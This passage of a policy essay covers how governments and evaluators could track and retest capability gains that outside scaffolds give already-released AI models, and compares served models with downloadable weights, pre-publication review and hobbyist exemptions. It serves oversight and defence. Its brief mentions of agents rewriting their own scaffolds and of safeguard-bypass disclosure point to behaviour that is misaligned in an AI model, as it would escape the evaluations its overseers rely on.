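A gain of 2 points gives a *g* of 1.1, 5 points gives nearly 1.3, and 10 points gives a little over 1.6. These gains equal about 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6 months of model progress. So the objection is mostly right about familiar software tasks, where a margin of 1.5 would cover a gain of 8 points.

METR noted in its 2024 study of GPT-4 that dangerous tasks may have more room for easy improvement than ordinary ones, because OpenAI hadn't already optimised the model for them. Large gains have also appeared where a model lacked a basic tool or faced an unfamiliar kind of problem, and a lab can't know in advance which dangerous tasks meet either condition.

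A lab that prefers to rely on margins can at least check its past estimates. Every few months, it could rerun an older model on the original danger tests, using the best scaffolds it can now obtain, including its customers'. It could then divide the new time horizon by the old one. If the lab had allowed for a *g* of 1.5 and the ratio was 2.4, its margin was too small for that kind of task.

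## Oversight of improvements made by academics and hobbyists

A government can require a lab to test a new scaffold before selling it. It can't do the same with doctoral students and hobbyists, because nobody knows which of them will make the next improvement, often including the people who will make it. The people who got GPT-3 to do arithmetic did so while playing a game, and they couldn't have described their discovery in advance to get a license.

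Current AI law puts no duties on a hobbyist who writes a scaffold at home. But many academics and hobbyists publish what they make, so the overseer's job is to observe their work rather than grant permission for it. This is easier in one respect than overseeing a lab, because anyone can download a public scaffold and run it, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about its internal techniques. However, people who want to misuse the model can download the scaffold on the same day, so the overseer has to be quick.

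### Watching what people publish

In a 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted that part of the EU code warned that the AI Office's few staff always had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow what was happening at the frontier. They recommended a foresight unit of technical experts. The code leaves much of the monitoring to labs, but a lab has little to gain from finding that a model it already sells is more dangerous than it reported, so a public body should monitor the frontier too.

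New scaffolds with a published score are few enough to review. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that 51 agents joined Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the three and a half months after its launch, using 17 types of scaffold that weren't there at the start. That is about five new types a month, which two or three engineers could read and try at a cost of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year. They would usually know about a new entry within a week or two.

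Forum posts are harder to follow because most contain a striking transcript but no score. Watchers could start with posts that include working code and a full log, then try to reproduce the result. Waiting for papers would avoid most of this work but cause long delays. For step-by-step prompting, someone who read the right posts would have had a lag of seven weeks instead of Matuschak's 19 months.

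### Retesting released models

Once watchers find a promising scaffold, someone has to measure what it does. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, point out that labs' safety frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training events, so a scaffold that changes between assessments goes unexamined. They are mainly concerned with agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, but the same gap exists when someone outside the lab rewrites one.

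They also propose, but haven't run, an experiment that would make a good template for retesting. Evaluators keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. For each scaffold, the evaluators count the tasks that the model solves in at least one of many attempts. This shows whether a scaffold lets the model solve new tasks or only helps it solve the same tasks sooner. For most dangers, an overseer should worry more about new tasks.

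The EU code's six-monthly updates only partly fill the gap. A lab can skip one if the model's capabilities haven't changed, and it might argue that someone else's scaffold doesn't change its model. That argument is weaker when the lab's case for the model's safety no longer holds, because the code then requires an update no matter who caused the problem.

Governments and universities already do some of the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Among public projects, the one described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) is probably the best basis for regular retesting. Its team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and their shared software cut the time needed from weeks to hours. But they tried at most two scaffolds on each benchmark.

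Ndzomga lists the costs of running agents on seven of those benchmarks. The median costs add up to about $790 per agent, and the highest add up to about $7,600. If evaluators tested five new scaffolds a month, each with three released models, they would spend about $140,000 a year at the median costs and nearly $1.4 million at the highest. Tests of dangerous skills would cost more, because experts have to read the results.

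A shorter test can save money. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks and still ranked agents well. The shorter test was much worse at predicting an agent's full score when the scaffold was unfamiliar. Whether a model has passed a danger level depends on its score, not its rank, so evaluators could use the short test to find the best public scaffold and then run the full test with that one.

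If evaluators retest every *T* months and each round takes *r* months, a scaffold that appears at a random time waits on average

$$\text{delay} = \frac{T}{2} + r$$

before anyone has a result. Quarterly tests that take a month give an average delay of two and a half months and a maximum of four.

When a model is served through an interface, the provider can change it between tests. If a score rises between January and July, the cause could be the scaffold or a change to the model. Evaluators can separate the two by running the old and new scaffolds in the same week. Downloaded weights don't have this problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) assesses what outsiders can verify about providers' changes to their models, including whether a provider gives its models stable version names and links its safety evaluations to the versions people use.

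### Prizes, panels and funded access

A public body can also pay people for their improvements. In late 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute did this through the programme described in *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty*. It offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved performance, and to pay for new tests of dangerous capabilities. People who reached the stage of building a test received £2,000 for computation and could expect £3,000 to £15,000 if the test succeeded. First proposals were due by 14 December and the last finished work by 15 March 2025, so an idea could take three months to become something the institute could use.

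A prize for showing higher capability would be more open and could reach people officials wouldn't have thought to ask. The evaluator would publish a model and its current score, then pay whoever beat that score by the most on hidden tasks. To avoid paying strangers to look for dangerous abilities, the evaluator should use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as long software repairs. Vetted staff could then try the winning scaffold on the dangerous tasks.

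Von Hippel recommends that governments subsidize user innovation only on the condition that innovators freely reveal their work, because otherwise governments may pay several people to invent the same thing separately. The same condition suits most prizes, but if an entry turns out to be useful mainly for causing harm, the winner should reveal it only to the evaluator.

No government seems to have a standing panel of lead users, although governments could use the lead-user method to find members. At £150 an hour, the middle of the range that the British institute paid test builders, 20 people working four hours a month would cost £144,000 a year. If the panel met monthly, it would discuss a new technique about two weeks after it appeared, on average. Members could also distinguish real discoveries from transcripts in which a technique worked by luck, and do so far faster than an inexperienced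 official. Membership would have to rotate, since a lead user can become an ordinary user within a year. Members who work for labs or agent companies would probably keep their most valuable techniques to themselves.

Academics mostly need access and computing credit. Once a model is on the market, the EU code requires its lab to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. Labs may not train on the test data without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. Free access uses computation that the lab could otherwise have sold, and choosing the evaluators probably takes weeks or months. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits and reviewed applications every three months. At Ndzomga's median prices, the full $1,000 would pay for testing one agent.

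### A scaffold that appears six months after release

Suppose two labs release equally capable models in January. One lab serves its model through an interface, and the other lets people download the weights. In July a doctoral student publishes a scaffold that makes both models much better at finding flaws in unfamiliar software. She built it to check open-source projects for bugs, and it could also help someone break into a company's network. With a watching team, a panel and an evaluator in place, events might go like this:

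| Weeks after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The student posts her code and a score |
| 2 | The watching team sees the score, and a panel member gets the code to work |
| 3 | The evaluator confirms a large gain with a short test of both models |
| 4–8 | The evaluator runs full tests of dangerous skills |
| 10 | Both labs and the government have the results |

Without the watching team, the first official check might be the labs' next six-monthly report. If the labs had written their last reports just before July, the next ones would come 26 weeks after publication, and they would help only if the labs' testers had heard of the student's scaffold.

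By week 10 the two labs have very different options.

| Measure | Model served through an interface | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limit tools, run time or number of requests | The lab can do this within days | Hosting companies can do it for their own customers |
| Admit only vetted users | The lab can do this | Too late for existing copies |
| Retrain the model | The new version replaces the old one for everyone | People can keep the old version |
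| Withdraw the model | Ends all use | Stops only new downloads from the official page |

The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the measures a lab should take if a risk becomes unacceptable, but no lab can recall a file from thousands of private computers.

The first lab could act before week 10 by temporarily limiting very heavy use after the short test, then lifting the limits if the full tests found nothing serious. This would annoy some customers, including people who use the student's scaffold to fix bugs. The second lab can warn people and train its next model more carefully, but it can't do much about the model it has already released.

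### Why downloadable weights need a larger margin

A served model stops improving when its provider retires it, but people can keep fine-tuning downloaded weights and building better scaffolds for them for as long as anyone wants to use them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that scaffolds can improve a model with fixed weights only up to some ceiling. If so, the gains from scaffolds must eventually shrink, but nobody can calculate the ceiling in advance.

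A lab that releases weights therefore needs a safety margin that lasts for the model's useful life, while a lab that serves its model needs one that lasts until the next test. Suppose public scaffolds lengthen a model's time horizon by 30% in the first year, and each later year brings half the previous year's gain. A served model with yearly tests needs a margin of 1.3. For the downloadable model, the gains multiply to

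$$1.3 \times 1.15 \times 1.075 \times \dots \approx 1.7$$

If the gains stayed at 30% a year instead, the factor after five years would be 3.7. These rates are invented, and real ones would differ by task.

A developer's responsibility for a downloadable model can also end while the model still poses a risk. Under the EU code, monitoring lasts until the developer retires the model from the market, but downloaded copies still work after that date. Someone else would have to pay for later tests, most obviously a public evaluator.

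A lab could reduce the uncertainty by releasing a model in stages. The EU code mentions holding back the weights at first as one possible safety measure. The lab could, for example, offer access only through an interface for six months while academics and hobbyists built scaffolds for the model. Evaluators could test the model with the best of these scaffolds, and the lab could use the results to decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers who need to study the weights would have to wait, and the tests would still miss anything that people invented later.

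### Should anyone review publications?

Review before publication is most justified when a technique has a clear dangerous use and little other value. For example, a scaffold that makes a model much better at planning how to produce a pathogen might help a few legitimate laboratories, but they could get it privately. Publication can't be undone, and the author may not be well qualified to judge the danger. Even a short delay would let AI developers add safeguards to the models they serve and give defenders time to prepare.

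Reviewing every scaffold would be a mistake, though, because it would block too many harmless ones. Suppose people publish 10,000 scaffolds a year, ten of them clearly dangerous, and reviewers catch nine of the ten but wrongly block 2% of the rest. They would block about 200 harmless scaffolds. If all ten dangerous scaffolds were among the 200 built for biology or for attacking networks, reviewing only those 200 with the same error rates would still catch nine and would wrongly block about four.

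Enforcement would be weak even then, because an author can post anonymously or from another country, and others can copy the code before anyone objects. In the United States, a mandatory system would also face a constitutional challenge. Torrance and von Hippel (2015) argue in *The Right to Innovate* that free speech protects people who share their designs, sometimes even when the information could lead to harm. They cite a 2012 appeals court decision in favour of a salesperson who had promoted unapproved uses of a drug.

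A delay also achieves little if someone else is about to publish the same idea. Suppose *k* other groups could each find and publish it with probability *q* in any month. The chance that a delay of *m* months keeps it out of public view is

$$P(\text{still unpublished}) = (1-q)^{km}$$

With *q* = 5% and a two-month delay, this is 81% for two other groups and 13% for twenty. Review is therefore more useful for techniques that need rare expertise than for a prompt that any curious person might try.

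Restrictions would also deprive defenders of knowledge, because the proposed watching team and evaluators depend on published work. A rule that scared careful academics out of publishing would not affect techniques that others keep secret. Software security has long dealt with this by having people report a flaw privately and publish it later. British agencies have welcomed similar reporting programmes for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The delay usually gives a software company time to fix the flaw, but nobody can fix model weights that people have already downloaded.

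Open research would suffer too if reviewers were slow or cautious. Most scaffolds are general tools, and a review of whether better file search might help criminals could keep a student from finishing a thesis. The EU code offers a precedent for a time limit. A lab's disclosure rules can't delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

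A reasonable policy would have academics and hobbyists who build tools for a few named dangerous fields send them to a public evaluator before publishing. They could publish after 30 business days unless the evaluator gave written reasons for a longer delay. Universities and funders could make this a condition of their support. The policy would miss anonymous hobbyists, but it would cover many of the people with the rare expertise to build such tools.

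### Can user innovators claim an exemption?

Von Hippel argues that governments should avoid burdening user innovators. He and Joachim Henkel concluded that society is probably better off when both users and manufacturers innovate than when only manufacturers do. Laws with other aims can cause what he calls "collateral damage" to user innovation. For example, an American law against copying software made it a crime to break copy protection, which people often have to do to modify a program they own.

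Individuals are especially easy to discourage because they expect only a small reward. Torrance and von Hippel give the example of a rule requiring a crash test for every modified car, which a manufacturer could afford but almost nobody who modifies a car at home could. Requiring a licence for scaffolds would similarly make hobbyists give up, because they don't have lawyers to handle the forms as labs do.

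The argument for leaving people alone is weaker when an invention can injure third parties. The effects von Hippel describes from his economic analysis with Henkel include prices, product variety and manufacturers' profits, but not injuries to third parties. Suppose a published scaffold saves 100,000 people $100 each, or $10 million in total. If publishing it also has more than a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $1 billion in damage and wouldn't otherwise have happened, it does more harm than good on average. For an ordinary scaffold, the chance is presumably far smaller.

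Torrance and von Hippel accept this limit. They say the right to innovate ends where it creates unreasonable risks for other people, and the case for regulation is stronger when others may be affected. People who experiment on themselves or drive a strange car on their own land have a lot of freedom. A scaffold doesn't fit this distinction well, because an agent running on a home computer can act on other people's computers. The inventor may also be blameless if someone who downloaded the code causes all the harm.

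So the argument holds for most improvements but fails for a small class. Torrance and von Hippel suggest rules that individuals can follow with very little effort or expense, noting that American regulators let hobbyists fly small model aircraft without a licence below 400 feet and far from airports. A similar rule for AI could exempt all work on models that stay well below the danger level even with good scaffolds. For work on other models, the rule could require people to isolate test agents from other people's systems and report any surprising dangerous result through a form that is free to submit. Torrance and von Hippel also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop an innovation, which is fair for a better coding tool. For work on pathogens, the person making the improvement should bear some of that burden because a mistake could be irreversible.

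### When preparation is the only measure left

No restriction can work once people have downloaded a capable model, the scaffold is public or easy to reinvent, and both run on equipment that many people own or can rent. The EU code already reflects part of this reasoning. It exempts labs from its security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

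Society can then only prepare for more people having the capability. For the student's scaffold, that means using it to find flaws in hospital and power-company software before attackers do, and paying for the repairs. Other dangers need different defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA or stronger proof of identity at banks.

Retesting is still worth doing at this stage, because defenders can use the results to estimate how much time they have. Suppose evaluators need two months to find that a served model has a dangerous skill with a public scaffold, and downloadable models reach the same level nine months after the scaffold appears. Defenders then have seven months. If repairing the most important systems takes a year, repairs that begin when the evaluators give their warning will finish five months too late. To finish in time, defenders would have to start from a forecast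 instead of a test result.

Some dangers may have no adequate defence. For those, the last real chance to prevent harm is before a lab publishes the model's weights, and the scaffold that makes the model dangerous may not exist by then.
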